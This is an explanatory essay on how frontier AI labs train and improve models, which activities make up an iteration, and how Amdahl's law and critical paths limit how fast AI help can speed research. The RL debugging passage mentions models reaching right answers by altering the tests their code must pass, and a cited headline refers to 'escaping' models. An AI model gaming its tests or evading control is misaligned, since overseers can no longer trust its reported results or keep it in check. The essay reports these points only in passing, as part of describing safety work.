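# How frontier AI models are improved, and which activities limit how fast a lab can iterate

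## How a frontier model is made and what counts as one iteration

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models, such as OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google, are called labs. Today's frontier models are large language models, programs that take in text, and often images, and produce text, computer code or commands for other software. A model's behavior depends on its parameters, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts little by little. Labs train models on clusters of thousands of linked GPUs, chips that do many multiplications at once.

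Labs improve their models largely by trial and error. Someone proposes a change, such as a stricter filter for web pages or a new kind of practice problem. Engineers build it and test it in an experiment, and if it helps, the lab includes it in one of its main models. An iteration is one pass through this cycle, called the iteration cycle, from the idea to its inclusion in a main model. Experiments on ideas that are discarded don't complete an iteration, so a lab runs far more experiments than iterations.

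### From raw text to a released model

Commercial labs disclose little about their training. One of the fullest public timetables comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data, code and training logs along with its models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute built a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. These are small compared with a frontier model, but the order of the work is much the same.

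The team began by cleaning about nine trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) from sources such as web pages, academic papers and computer code. It then chose a mix of 5.9 trillion for the first stage of training, and small trial runs helped decide what went into that mix. The team worked out its whole recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then applied it quickly to the 32-billion model.

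Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. At every point in the text, the model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this took about nine and a half days on 512 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024, including crashes and restarts. Two short stages followed, one on material such as mathematics and code and one on long documents, bringing the total to roughly 47 days. The result is a base model, which can continue a text plausibly but is poor at carrying out requests.

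Post-training is all the training after that, and it shapes the model's skills and behaviour. Ettinger and colleagues did it in three stages, training the model first on worked examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model makes several attempts at a task, a program or a rubric scores each attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The task, the scorer and the software in which the model attempts the task together make up an RL environment. In *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), a set of experiments on long documents, each training step used 128 tasks with eight attempts at each, or 1,024 attempts, and a run consisted of 50 or 100 steps.

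Producing those attempts is inference, which means running a trained model to get output from it. Answering a customer's question is also inference, so this work uses chips both during training and after release.

An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. Labs run evaluations throughout development, because every choice between two candidate models requires one, and again at the end to decide whether a model is good enough and safe enough to use. The Olmo team spent 36 hours training candidates on worked examples, then about 12 hours evaluating and merging them and confirming its choice. Once a model has passed its tests, the lab's staff can use it for coding and research, and the lab may later release it to the public.

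In practice, the stages overlap. The Olmo team put instructions and worked reasoning into the last part of pretraining to prepare the model for post-training. In *The Five Camps of Language Model Development* (2025), the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel thinks that many frontier models come from semi-isolated teams that separately handle the model's design, the data and so on, and that this division is probably holding progress back. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the research group Epoch AI chose not to sort its list of AI research tasks by stage, partly because tasks like writing experiment code recur in every stage. Dividing the work into stages is still the easiest way to see where the time goes.

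### What an experiment is at each scale

A typical experiment compares a training run that has something changed with a run without the change. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025), which describes a project that used language models to propose new model designs, shows how small these runs can be. Its models are far too small to be of practical use. With well-optimised code, a model with 14 million parameters trains in 46 seconds on a machine with eight GPUs, and one with 70 million takes a little over eight minutes, or about one GPU-hour. The project budgeted for 1,000 runs at 14 million parameters, 400 at 31 million, 150 at 70 million and 40 at 125 million. Larger models get fewer runs because each run takes longer, so each size uses about a quarter of the machine's time. The whole series would take that machine between 5 and 28 days, depending on how efficient the code was.

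Larger trials start with models that already have some ability. In *PriFT* (2026), a study of training on example answers, a run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model took about an hour on four GPUs, and the standard evaluation took another 20 minutes. An RL run in the same project took seven hours, and the researchers stopped every RL run at a fixed budget because they lacked the resources to train each model until it stopped improving. Pretraining experiments take more compute. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a short warm-up stage before ordinary pretraining. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the ordinary pretraining alone took 71 hours on 16 GPUs. It covered 21 billion tokens, less than a two-hundredth of what the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model was trained on.

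There is less documentation of how projects divide their trials among these sizes. The Interconnects newsletter article *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* gives figures for Tülu 3, a 2024 post-training project at the Allen Institute. About 80% of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and finished in under a day. About 19% used a 70-billion-parameter model and took two to three days. Only a handful used the full 405-billion-parameter model, each running on 256 GPUs for several days. The team's principle was to use the smallest model that gave a reliable signal.

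A lab can sometimes test settings at full scale and keep the best run. To choose the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) for the first part of post-training, Ettinger and colleagues trained four copies of the 32-billion-parameter model side by side, each on 256 GPUs. The four runs filled the entire cluster for a day and a half, and the best candidate went on to the next step. Labs can't choose the settings of a frontier pretraining run this way. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A lab that commits that many GPUs to one run has to choose its settings from the results of smaller runs.

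### Three clocks

A lab keeps time by three clocks at once, and estimates of its speed go wrong when they mix them up.

An experiment takes hours to weeks. In *Beyond Reward Engineering*, published in June 2026, an RL experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model took about 50 hours on 16 GPUs, or half an hour for each of its 100 steps. One on a 4-billion-parameter model took 22 hours. These times cover only the run. The researcher also has to write the code, wait for free chips and interpret the result.

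A post-training run can take weeks. After releasing Olmo 3 in late 2025, the Allen Institute picked up its most successful RL run again, using 224 GPUs. A further 21 days of training turned the result into Olmo 3.1 Think, a better model on the same base. Those 21 days used less than an eighth of the GPU time of the main pretraining phase but lasted nearly half as long, so a run that uses relatively little compute can still take a long time. A project can also take much longer than its final run. The original post-training of Olmo 3 took about nine days with an existing recipe, whereas the Tülu 3 project, whose team had to find much of its recipe, ran from mid-July to 21 November 2024.

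The time needed to make a new base model is measured in months. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Singh, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with 400 billion parameters from the American company Arcee. Pretraining took 33 days on new Nvidia chips, and VentureBeat quotes Lucas Atkins of Arcee as saying that the previous generation of chips would probably have needed two to three months. Arcee released two smaller models of the same family before that run finished, according to *The Trinity Manifesto*. *Apertus* (2025) estimates about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs for a Swiss open model with 70 billion parameters, once everything is working. These figures leave out most of the research. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days from the start of training to the last evaluation, and add that substantial changes or new research ideas could have made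 this much longer.

How long one iteration takes depends on whether an idea changes pretraining or post-training. Post-training improvements can be added more or less continuously, as Interconnects explains, while pretraining improvements have to wait for one of a few big runs each year. A better way to score RL attempts might take two days to test and reach a main model within weeks. A better filter for pretraining data might also take two days to test, but then have to wait half a year for the next base model. Using AI tools to write the filter in an hour would not shorten that wait.

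### Why release dates are a poor measure

Outsiders see releases, and it is tempting to time a lab by the months between them. This can mislead in both directions.

A model can exist for months before the public has access to it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October 2026 that the company had held its Mythos model back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company. An OpenAI model that made news in May 2026 for its mathematics was still unreleased in July, as the news site Transformer reported in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. Staff can use such models in the meantime, and according to Transformer, the models increasingly shape the development of their successors. The next round of training can also start before the release. *Path to Astra* dates OpenAI's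 restart of a large RL run, one of those it had held back for future versions of Astra, to 28 August 2026. The public release of Astra began on 3 September.

It is hard to say how far labs' internal models are ahead of the models they have released. Madison Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), and sources told her that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources are anonymous, and "far more" is not a measurement. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives reasons to expect the lag between internal and public models to grow. A public release requires filters against misuse, user interfaces, arrangements with cloud companies, legal work,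 and extra training in skills such as slide design that don't help with AI research. This work takes time that a lab could spend on its next model. If research speeds up, the same lag in months would also mean a larger gap in ability. Patel is forecasting from labs' incentives, though the work he lists is real.

Frequent releases don't show that all of a lab's work is moving. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, covers the essay, and StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the passage. Anthropic had released two models on 9 November,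 and its release dates would not have revealed the delay. Tech Trenches fairly objects that nobody outside the company ever saw the original November date. The same objection applies to almost every statement about a lab's internal speed, including the flattering ones.

### The progress multiplier

Since labs now use their own models to do research, a estimate of their pace needs a number for how much this helps. The usual one is the progress multiplier: how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than it would without. If a lab with AI help makes in four months the progress that would have taken the same lab twelve months without it, the multiplier is 12 divided by 4, or 3. In general,

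M = T(without AI help) / T(with AI help),

where both times are for the same amount of research progress, by the same people with the same chips. Nobody can observe the time without AI help once everyone at the lab is using it, so somebody has to estimate it.

The multiplier measures how much AI help speeds up research, not how many products a lab releases. Turning one base model into five products instead of two does not raise it, and neither does clearing a backlog of finished models in a single month. A lab that doubles its cluster will probably move faster, but the multiplier excludes the part of that speedup that would have happened without AI help.

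An iteration includes time spent waiting. For the lab that needs four months with AI help and twelve without, a six-week delay that AI help cannot shorten raises the times to five and a half months and thirteen and a half. The multiplier falls from 3 to about 2.5, although the AI tools are as good as before.

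## Drawing up the list of activities

AI help shortens some parts of an iteration but not others, so estimating a lab's pace requires a list of the parts. Any work missing from the list biases the estimate, because it is counted as taking no time. In April 2025, it became clear during an argument about a forecast how little of such a list existed outside the labs.

### An argument over what to leave out

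The forecast AI 2027 describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and make it many times faster. Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, replied on LessWrong with *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process can save no more time than that part took. Newman objected that the forecast said little about AI research work beyond designing, running and analysing experiments. Labs also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs, test for safety and do "vibe checks", in which staff try a model out informally. He expected the work to become more varied. Coding, legal analysis and business planning might each need their own synthetic data (training material that a model writes) and way of judging answers, probably with help from experts.

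Newman wanted to know how much AI speeds up each activity, which requires a list of the activities, and he knew of no serious attempt to write one. In the comments, a reader with the username roottwo offered a first pass in six parts:

- Algorithmic research: choosing research questions, designing and carrying out experiments, and interpreting the findings.
- Machine-learning engineering: building and maintaining the software that trains a model across many chips.
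- Data: collecting, filtering and cleaning it, hiring people to write or check it, and generating synthetic data.
- Safety: red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults), interpretability (studying what happens inside it), safety evaluations, and using AI to help oversee AI.
- Productization: interface design, performance for users, legal compliance, policy and marketing.
- Physical compute: buying GPUs, building and managing data centers, and securing electricity.

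In considering how quickly a lab could iterate internally, roottwo set aside data, safety and productization, leaving research, engineering and physical compute. In roottwo's view, an AI system that could do the jobs of a researcher and a coder would cover research and engineering, even if those jobs were defined narrowly. As for physical compute, roottwo only suspected that it was messier than it looked.

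The idea of excluding data came from Eli Lifland, a participant in the discussion who had worked on AI 2027. He said the forecast's progress multiplier covered everything that researchers and engineers in AI companies currently do to make models better at AI research. He was inclined to leave out what other staff do, and the main example he could think of was data collection, which he thought should be counted separately. AI 2027 also left out the gains from using newer models to generate synthetic data, because the forecasters wanted the multiplier to measure research skill, but Lifland was unsure about that choice. He had not put much effort into drawing the boundary and didn't expect it to matter much. He thought that AI systems would improve fairly evenly across the activities, and that the key skill was research taste (choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results),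 which carried over well from one field to another.

Newman expected AI systems to be far better at some activities than at others. If so, it matters a great deal which activities the list includes. He asked whether the typical work of someone with a doctorate in machine learning makes up 95%, 50% or less of what goes into a better model. Nobody who replied gave a figure. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that expertise outside machine learning and software is almost never important for building more generally capable systems. He said getting data from people might be an exception, but he thought labs would eventually stop needing that data.

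They differ most over work whose quality is hard to score. Newman doubts that a lab can rapidly improve a model's answers to subjective questions if it has no good way to judge them. Greenblatt thinks the text on the internet might be enough to train a superhuman creative writer, even if nobody involved understood creative writing well. Neither cited an experiment to support these views.

Much data work belongs on the list by Lifland's own test, because researchers and engineers do it. For example, the small trial runs used to develop Olmo 3's pretraining mix were ordinary experiments on data. Leaving data work out makes sense if the aim is to isolate how good AI systems are at research, but not if the aim is to measure how fast a lab can iterate, because many iterations have to wait for that work.

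Productization is easier to leave off the list, since the lab's staff can use a model before it is marketed. It still affects the cycle indirectly, because serving customers uses chips that could run experiments. There is a stronger case for including safety, since OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training on safety grounds in 2026.

### Eight researchers in 2024

Epoch AI had published a partial list eight months before Newman's post. Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*, draws on hour-long interviews with eight researchers and engineers about their work and the prospects for automating it. Four of them had experience developing large language models, at frontier labs or on leading open-source projects.

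The activities they described fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Owen divided some of these further. Creating hypotheses covers choosing a research direction and planning the next experiment in detail, and a senior researcher may leave the detailed planning to a junior one. Designing experiments includes writing a first working version, making existing code faster or less wasteful, and fixing errors. Running experiments includes organising the work across many chips and watching the runs.

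Most of the interviewees called planning vital, but their accounts suggested that it takes little dedicated time, whereas all eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. A list of activities ranked by hours would therefore put choosing a topic near the bottom, although a poor choice can waste the rest of the project. Only two interviewees described running experiments as a distinct set of tasks. It was a large part of the job for both, and one kept a spreadsheet of training jobs by hand. Interviewees who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them, so a list that relied on academics alone could easily miss one of the main activities at a frontier lab.

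The interviewees' forecasts have proved less accurate than their descriptions. All eight expected automation over the next five years to centre on coding and debugging. Four expected better assistants but little full automation, and only two expected AI agents (programs that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision) to implement experiments from a written description. One interviewee called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. Two years later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on the company's own measurements, but such a system is close to what the two interviewees who forecast agents had expected by 2029.

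### Epoch's six phases

In June 2026, Epoch AI published a much longer list, which Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho compiled from earlier literature and brainstorming. It appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter for more opinionated pieces, which presents its writers' views and not necessarily the organisation's.

The three worried about what they called streetlighting, which means extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. A benchmark might show that an AI system can adjust a small model, while a researcher's job involves coordinating five projects in a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. A list of tasks lets a forecaster see which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers.

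Economists studying automation usually start with O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations and the tasks in each. Its closest entry to a frontier AI researcher has 15 tasks, and one is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch's writers set out to do the same job in finer detail for a single line of work. They grouped more than sixty tasks into six categories that follow the research cycle:

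- Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design the research ideas and the engineering specifications.
- Build the code and the datasets.
- Run training and evaluations, and keep the hardware and the service to customers working.
- Analyze experiments, models, their use after release and outside research.
- Communicate findings, feedback, progress and decisions.

Each category contains subcategories with their own inputs and outputs. Run, for example, has three. Monitoring means watching training and evaluation runs, catching problems as they appear and getting runs back on course. Hardware operations keeps large clusters working and in use, and helps them recover quickly from faults. Inference reliability engineering keeps the service to customers stable. Recording each activity's inputs and outputs helps find gaps in the list. If Run needs a finished benchmark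 and no listed activity produces one, the list is incomplete.

Epoch AI's writers also rated how far current AI systems automate each task, on a scale from 0 to 5:

| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do most of the work and review everything |
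| 3 | Large pieces, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
| 4 | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

At level 2, for example, an engineer writes the program that scores attempts at an RL task, and an AI tool suggests passages of code. At level 4, the engineer describes what a good attempt looks like, an AI system drafts the program, and the engineer corrects the draft and approves the result.

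The writers based the ratings on their own judgement, which they call quite subjective. They suggest that others could test such judgements with internal benchmarks, surveys of researchers or logs of AI use. OpenAI has since used the six phases to sort the output of its own agents.

A highly rated task can also be slow, because the scale describes who does the work, not how long it takes. An agent that monitors a two-day training run without help earns a 5, but the run still takes two days. An average over all the tasks doesn't measure speed either, because it gives writing a memo the same weight as choosing a pretraining recipe. Epoch AI also points out that AI systems may not need some of the tasks. Agents that can share results directly may have no use for the memo. Future systems might even improve in ways that look nothing like today's research, and a list of human tasks would then miss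 most of the process.

They split a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They split tasks especially finely where the work needs taste, such as deciding whether to try a post-training recipe at larger scale, because people disagree about how soon AI could make such judgments. This rule suits a study of automation, but estimating a lab's pace also calls for splitting a task whenever its parts wait for different things. For example, when a lab tests a new filter, writing the filter waits for an engineer, the trial run waits for chips, and judging the result waits for a researcher with time to look at it.

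### Sorting by function, stage or phase

roottwo sorted the work by function, that is, by the kind of expertise it needs. The result resembles a company's departments, which makes it convenient for counting staff and spending. Its weakness is that most improvements need several departments, and a list by function doesn't show the points where work passes from one to another and may sit waiting.

Sorting activities by training stage reflects timing better, because the stage determines how long a finished improvement waits for its main run. Epoch decided against it, partly because some tasks recur across stages and others don't fit any stage, particularly since real training no longer follows a simple sequence. But Epoch didn't rule it out for other purposes, and labeling each idea with its stage is useful for estimating pace.

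Sorting activities by phase follows an idea from proposal to result and shows the hand-offs. The order is only approximate, because Owen's interviewees moved back and forth between phases, and an unexpected result could lead to a new round of hypotheses and small experiments. A list by phase also doesn't show who does the work. For instance, running things can mean a researcher launching a trial or a technician replacing a failed chip.

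Comparing the two lists makes up for much of this. The table below has roottwo's six parts as rows and Epoch's six phases as columns. Where each activity goes is a judgement, and some could go in more than one cell. Italics mark work that roottwo's list does not name.

| | Decide | Design | Build | Run | Analyze | Communicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic research | Choose questions; *choose which changes enter the main model* | Plan experiments | Write experiment code; *write evaluations* | Carry out trial runs | Interpret findings | *Report results, including failures* |
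| Engineering | *Choose which software to improve* | *Specify the training system* | Build training software; *review and merge code* | *Watch runs and repair them* | *Trace errors to their causes* | *Help colleagues with technical problems* |
| Data | *Choose skills to teach* | *Specify practice tasks and scorers* | Collect, clean and generate data; *build RL environments* | *Run filters and data generators* | Check quality | *Brief outside experts* |
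| Safety | *Choose risks to test for* | *Plan tests* | Write safety evaluations | Red-team models; oversee them with AI | Study the inside of models | *Advise on whether to proceed* |
| Productization | *Choose features* | Design the interface | Make the product faster | *Keep the service stable* | *Study customers' feedback* | Marketing; legal and policy work |
| Physical compute | *Divide GPUs between projects* | *Plan capacity* | Buy GPUs; build data centers; secure power | Manage data centers; *recover from faults* | *Measure how busy the chips are* | *Announce outages and schedules* |

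Some of the italic entries are small jobs that roottwo would no doubt have counted under a neighbouring item, but four others are more serious omissions.

The first is writing evaluations. roottwo mentions only safety evaluations, but a lab needs a test every time it compares two candidate models. Newman's shorter list included designing evaluations, so it was better on this point than roottwo's reply.

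Monitoring runs is also missing. "Carrying out experiments" could include it, but that phrase suggests little more than starting a run. Owen's interviewees described checking logs, finding cluster faults and resolving errors, and they thought this work was repetitive, time-consuming and promising for automation.

roottwo's list also leaves out merging changes, and Epoch's six phases have no separate place for it either. Part of it is a decision about which changes to accept, and part is the work of reviewing code and combining it. The review can become a queue. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude produced more code.

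Allocating compute is a different activity from buying it, and roottwo includes only the buying. Buying GPUs affects experiments months later, while allocating the existing GPUs determines which experiments can run this week. In Epoch's taxonomy, allocation falls under Decide, and Owen's interviewees treated it as part of organising large training jobs.

The comparison also shows gaps in Epoch's phases. They describe research, so buying electricity and marketing a product don't fit them well. An estimator interested only in research can leave those cells out if they record the reason with the estimate.

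### One recipe through the table

Another way to test the table is to follow a single idea through it, which exposes missing steps. Suppose a lab's model handles hour-long coding tasks well but goes off track on day-long ones, and a researcher proposes a new RL recipe.

A recipe is the set of choices that defines a training run. In Prime Intellect's open RL software, the settings include the training algorithm, the sources of practice tasks and the weight given to each, and which environments to evaluate on and how often. Another setting limits how out of date an attempt may be. The model keeps changing during training, so by the time a long attempt ends, the version that produced it may be several updates old. A higher limit lets training run faster, but the attempts may differ more from what the current model would do.

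The idea may have come from customers' complaints, which product staff passed on. A research lead weighs it against other proposals, and someone responsible for the cluster decides how many GPUs it gets. Safety staff consider whether a model that can work unattended for a day needs tests that the current model doesn't.

The researcher wants to give long tasks more weight and to allow older attempts. If a single trial changed both settings and the score rose, nobody would know which change had helped, so the researcher needs four runs: one with neither change, one with each change alone, and one with both. Suppose each takes 50 hours on 16 GPUs, like the run on an 8-billion-parameter model in *Beyond Reward Engineering*. The four runs use 3,200 GPU-hours. With 64 GPUs they can run side by side and finish in 50 hours. With 16 they have to run one after another, which takes 200 hours, or more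 than eight days, so the allocation decision alone can make the experiment four times as long.

Data staff first have to build RL environments for the long tasks. They keep some tasks out of training so that the evaluation measures general skill rather than familiarity with the training tasks. Engineers adapt the training program to longer attempts, and a colleague reviews the code. During the runs, a person or an agent watches for crashes and for signs that the attempts have drifted too far from the current model, while the cluster's operators deal with faulty machines.

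When the score rises less than the researcher hoped, the researcher has to find out whether the recipe is weak or something else is wrong. *Auriel's RL Pet Peeves*, a practitioner's guide, suggests looking first at the harness, the software that presents the task and tools to the model. If a person could not solve the task with exactly the information the model received, the task was broken before training began, and the researcher should repair it rather than retrain the model. The next check is whether the model reaches right answers by a shortcut that the scorer missed, such as altering the tests its code is supposed to pass. If so, the scores have been rewarding the wrong behaviour, and training needs added examples that defeat the shortcut. Safety staff will want to read the same attempts, since a model that tampers with its tests may do so elsewhere.

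Once the recipe works, the researcher writes up the results, including the failed variants, and asks the people in charge of the main model to adopt it, which takes the idea back to the Decide column. Other teams also have changes that worked, and two changes that each help alone may interfere when combined, so the combination has to be tested too. Engineers then merge the code, and the recipe becomes part of the next main post-training run.

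An idea usually goes through the activities in the table more than once. One of Owen's interviewees expected to need about five rounds of debugging to implement a fairly complex training method. If the long-task scorer turns out to be faulty after the four runs have finished, the lab has to rebuild it and repeat the runs, which takes another 50 hours even with 64 GPUs. An estimator therefore needs to know how long one pass through each activity takes and how many passes an idea usually needs.

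## Testing which activity limits the pace

Once an estimator has a time for each activity, the next step is to work out how much sooner an iteration would end if one activity went faster. The basic rule comes from computer engineering. In 1967, the engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up a program only so far, because some steps have to happen one after another.

### Amdahl's law

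Take a cycle whose steps follow one another, and let w_i stand for the share of the total time that step i takes, so that the shares add up to 1. If AI help makes step i go s_i times as fast, the step now takes w_i / s_i of the old total. Adding up the steps gives the length of the new cycle as a fraction of the old one, and the overall speed-up S is the inverse of that fraction:

S = 1 / Σ(w_i / s_i)

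A step that gets no help has an s_i of 1, and a step that becomes slower has an s_i below 1.

Suppose an activity takes 40% of the cycle and AI makes it 10 times faster. The activity now takes 4% of the old cycle time and the rest still takes 60%, so the new cycle is 64% as long as the old one. The overall speedup, S, is 1 / 0.64, or about 1.56. Making the activity instantaneous would raise S only to 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67. If AI doesn't speed up a share u of the original cycle, S can't exceed 1 / u, however fast everything else becomes.

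Even a tiny share of work that AI doesn't speed up can limit how much faster progress can go. In the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman imagined 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of the work. In this example, AI systems are vastly better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40, and little or no help with ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can go at most 100 times faster.

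*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people working with AI agents. Agents replace processors in the formula, and the new part of a task, which needs a person's thought, replaces the steps that processors can't share. The paper also cites Gustafson's law, a 1988 reply to Amdahl. People who get more processors often take on more work instead of finishing the old work sooner. A lab with faster coding might likewise run more experiments in the same time, and S would not count the value of the extra ones.

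### A cycle of 22 days

The invented cycle below shows how the calculation works. A researcher writes the code for an experiment, waits for chips, runs the experiment and analyses the result. A colleague then reviews the change and merges it. In this example, a day of someone's work costs $2,000 and the chips cost $120,000.

| Step | Calendar days | Person-days | Cost | Cycle speed-up if this step goes 10 times faster |
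|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5 | 5 | $10,000 | 1.26 |
| Queueing for chips | 1 | 0 | $0 | 1.04 |
| Running | 10 | 0.5 | $121,000 | 1.69 |
| Analysing | 2 | 2 | $4,000 | 1.09 |
| Reviewing | 4 | 0.5 | $1,000 | 1.20 |
| Total | 22 | 8 | $136,000 | |

Making coding 10 times faster cuts it from five days to half a day. This shortens the cycle from 22 days to 17.5, so iteration is 1.26 times as fast. Running is the limiting activity, because the same speedup there would save nine days instead of 4.5. Faster coding makes running even more limiting, raising its share of the cycle from 45% to 57%.

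The result depends on whether the shares are measured in calendar time, staff time or money. Coding takes 5 of the 8 person-days, so the tenfold improvement cuts the staff time per cycle by a factor of 2.3. It saves $9,000 of the $136,000 cost, a factor of 1.07. All three figures are correct, but only the calendar-time figure measures the pace. The staff-time figure shows how many more projects the same people could handle if nothing else held them up, and the cost figure shows how much money the lab could save or spend elsewhere.

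Published figures often concern staff time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one reading of such a claim, that the AI would be worth as much to Anthropic as having its technical staff work four hours for every hour they work now. Applying that figure to the whole lab's speed assumes that experiments, queues and everything else also go four times faster.

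Speeding up one step can also slow down another. If faster coding produces so much code that a review takes six days instead of four, the cycle takes 19.5 days and S falls from 1.26 to 1.13.

### When the mix of work changes

Amdahl's law assumes that the new cycle contains the same work as the old one. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, compared that assumption with a figure from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa supposed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding then took no time, researchers could only double their other work, so they could use only twice as much code, and an eightfold rise would be impossible.

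So either extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, or much of the extra code is worth little. Kwa thinks code can make up for a good deal of the shortage, though he notes that others at METR disagree. But he also says that AI may use more lines to do the same thing and that researchers may now write code they hardly need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

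How easily one kind of work can replace another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, has a large effect on the ceiling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a general formula for the most research that a fixed number of people could produce with unlimited computing power, when AI does a share α of the tasks:

ceiling = L × (1 − α)^(−1 / (1 − σ))

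In the formula, L is the human workforce and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is 0, tasks cannot replace one another, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. With 99% of tasks automated, research can then go at most 100 times faster than with people alone. When σ is 0.5, the limit is 10,000 times. Amdahl's law is therefore a safe starting point only for work that nothing else can replace.

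### The critical path

In the 22-day cycle, every step waits for the one before. Real projects run some steps in parallel, so speeding up a large piece of work may save no time. The critical path is the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the previous one, and speeding up a step shortens the project only if the step is on that path.

Suppose the analysis also needs a new evaluation. A colleague starts writing it when the run starts and finishes in six days, four days before the run ends. An AI tool that writes the evaluation in an hour would save the colleague nearly six days of work, but the cycle would still take 22 days. Now suppose the lab gets more chips and the run takes three days instead of ten. The analysis has to wait for the evaluation, so the cycle falls only to 18 days. The evaluation is now on the critical path, and the AI tool would shorten the cycle to 15 days.

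Amdahl's formula still works here if each activity's share is measured as a share of the critical path, but the estimator has to check after each large speed-up whether that path has changed. The path can also include long waits that people may not think of as work. For a new pretraining filter, almost all of the critical path is the wait for the next base model.

### What overlapping cycles change

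Researchers usually have other work to do during a ten-day run. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the part of AI 2027 that estimates progress multipliers, describes a typical month at a lab. Most of the chips work on one big training run, and several teams share the rest. Each team does about one small run a week, with very small runs in between to debug its code. While one team writes code or studies its results, the chips run another team's experiments.

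When projects overlap, the time between finished ideas differs from the time each idea takes from start to finish. In the example, a researcher works eight days on each project, including half a day reviewing a colleague's code in return for the colleague's review. The researcher could finish a project every eight days by starting the next one during each run. But with enough chips for only one run at a time, the researcher gets a result every ten days.

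The gain in output from faster coding depends on how many chips each researcher has. Making coding 10 times faster cuts the researcher's work per project from eight days to 3.5. If the chips produce one result every ten days, each idea arrives 4.5 days sooner, but the number of ideas per month doesn't change. With enough chips for two runs at a time, the chips can produce a result every five days. Without faster coding, the researcher's eight days of work would then be the limit. Faster coding lets projects finish every five days instead, which raises output by 60%.

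Running experiments in parallel doesn't save time when each one builds on the last. Ten successive experiments of 22 days take 220 days however many people the lab hires, while faster coding cuts that to 175 days. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers what would happen if research were hard to do in parallel after AI systems took it over. A mild constraint would slow the acceleration, and a severe one would prevent it. The article's chart of this is conceptual and doesn't measure how severe the constraint is.

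Faster coding also affects how many projects a lab should run at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a lab's best team would go only about 1.5 times as fast if it had all of the lab's compute instead of a fifth, because the chips would be mostly idle while the team wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the team could go about five times as fast with all the compute. The lab could then put all its compute into one project, finish it and move on to the next.

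### Three tests

These calculations require knowing how long each activity takes, which outsiders rarely know and lab staff may not have recorded. Three simpler tests can suggest which activity limits the pace, though each can mislead on its own.

Work tends to pile up in front of the activity that limits the pace. The average wait is the number of items waiting divided by the number finished per day. If 12 code changes are waiting and reviewers finish three a day, a new change waits four days, even if reading it takes an hour. A queue that stays the same length adds a fixed delay, but one that grows every week means work is arriving faster than the people or machines can handle it. A queue for chips is harder to interpret, because researchers who pay nothing for GPU time have little reason to hold back runs of doubtful value.

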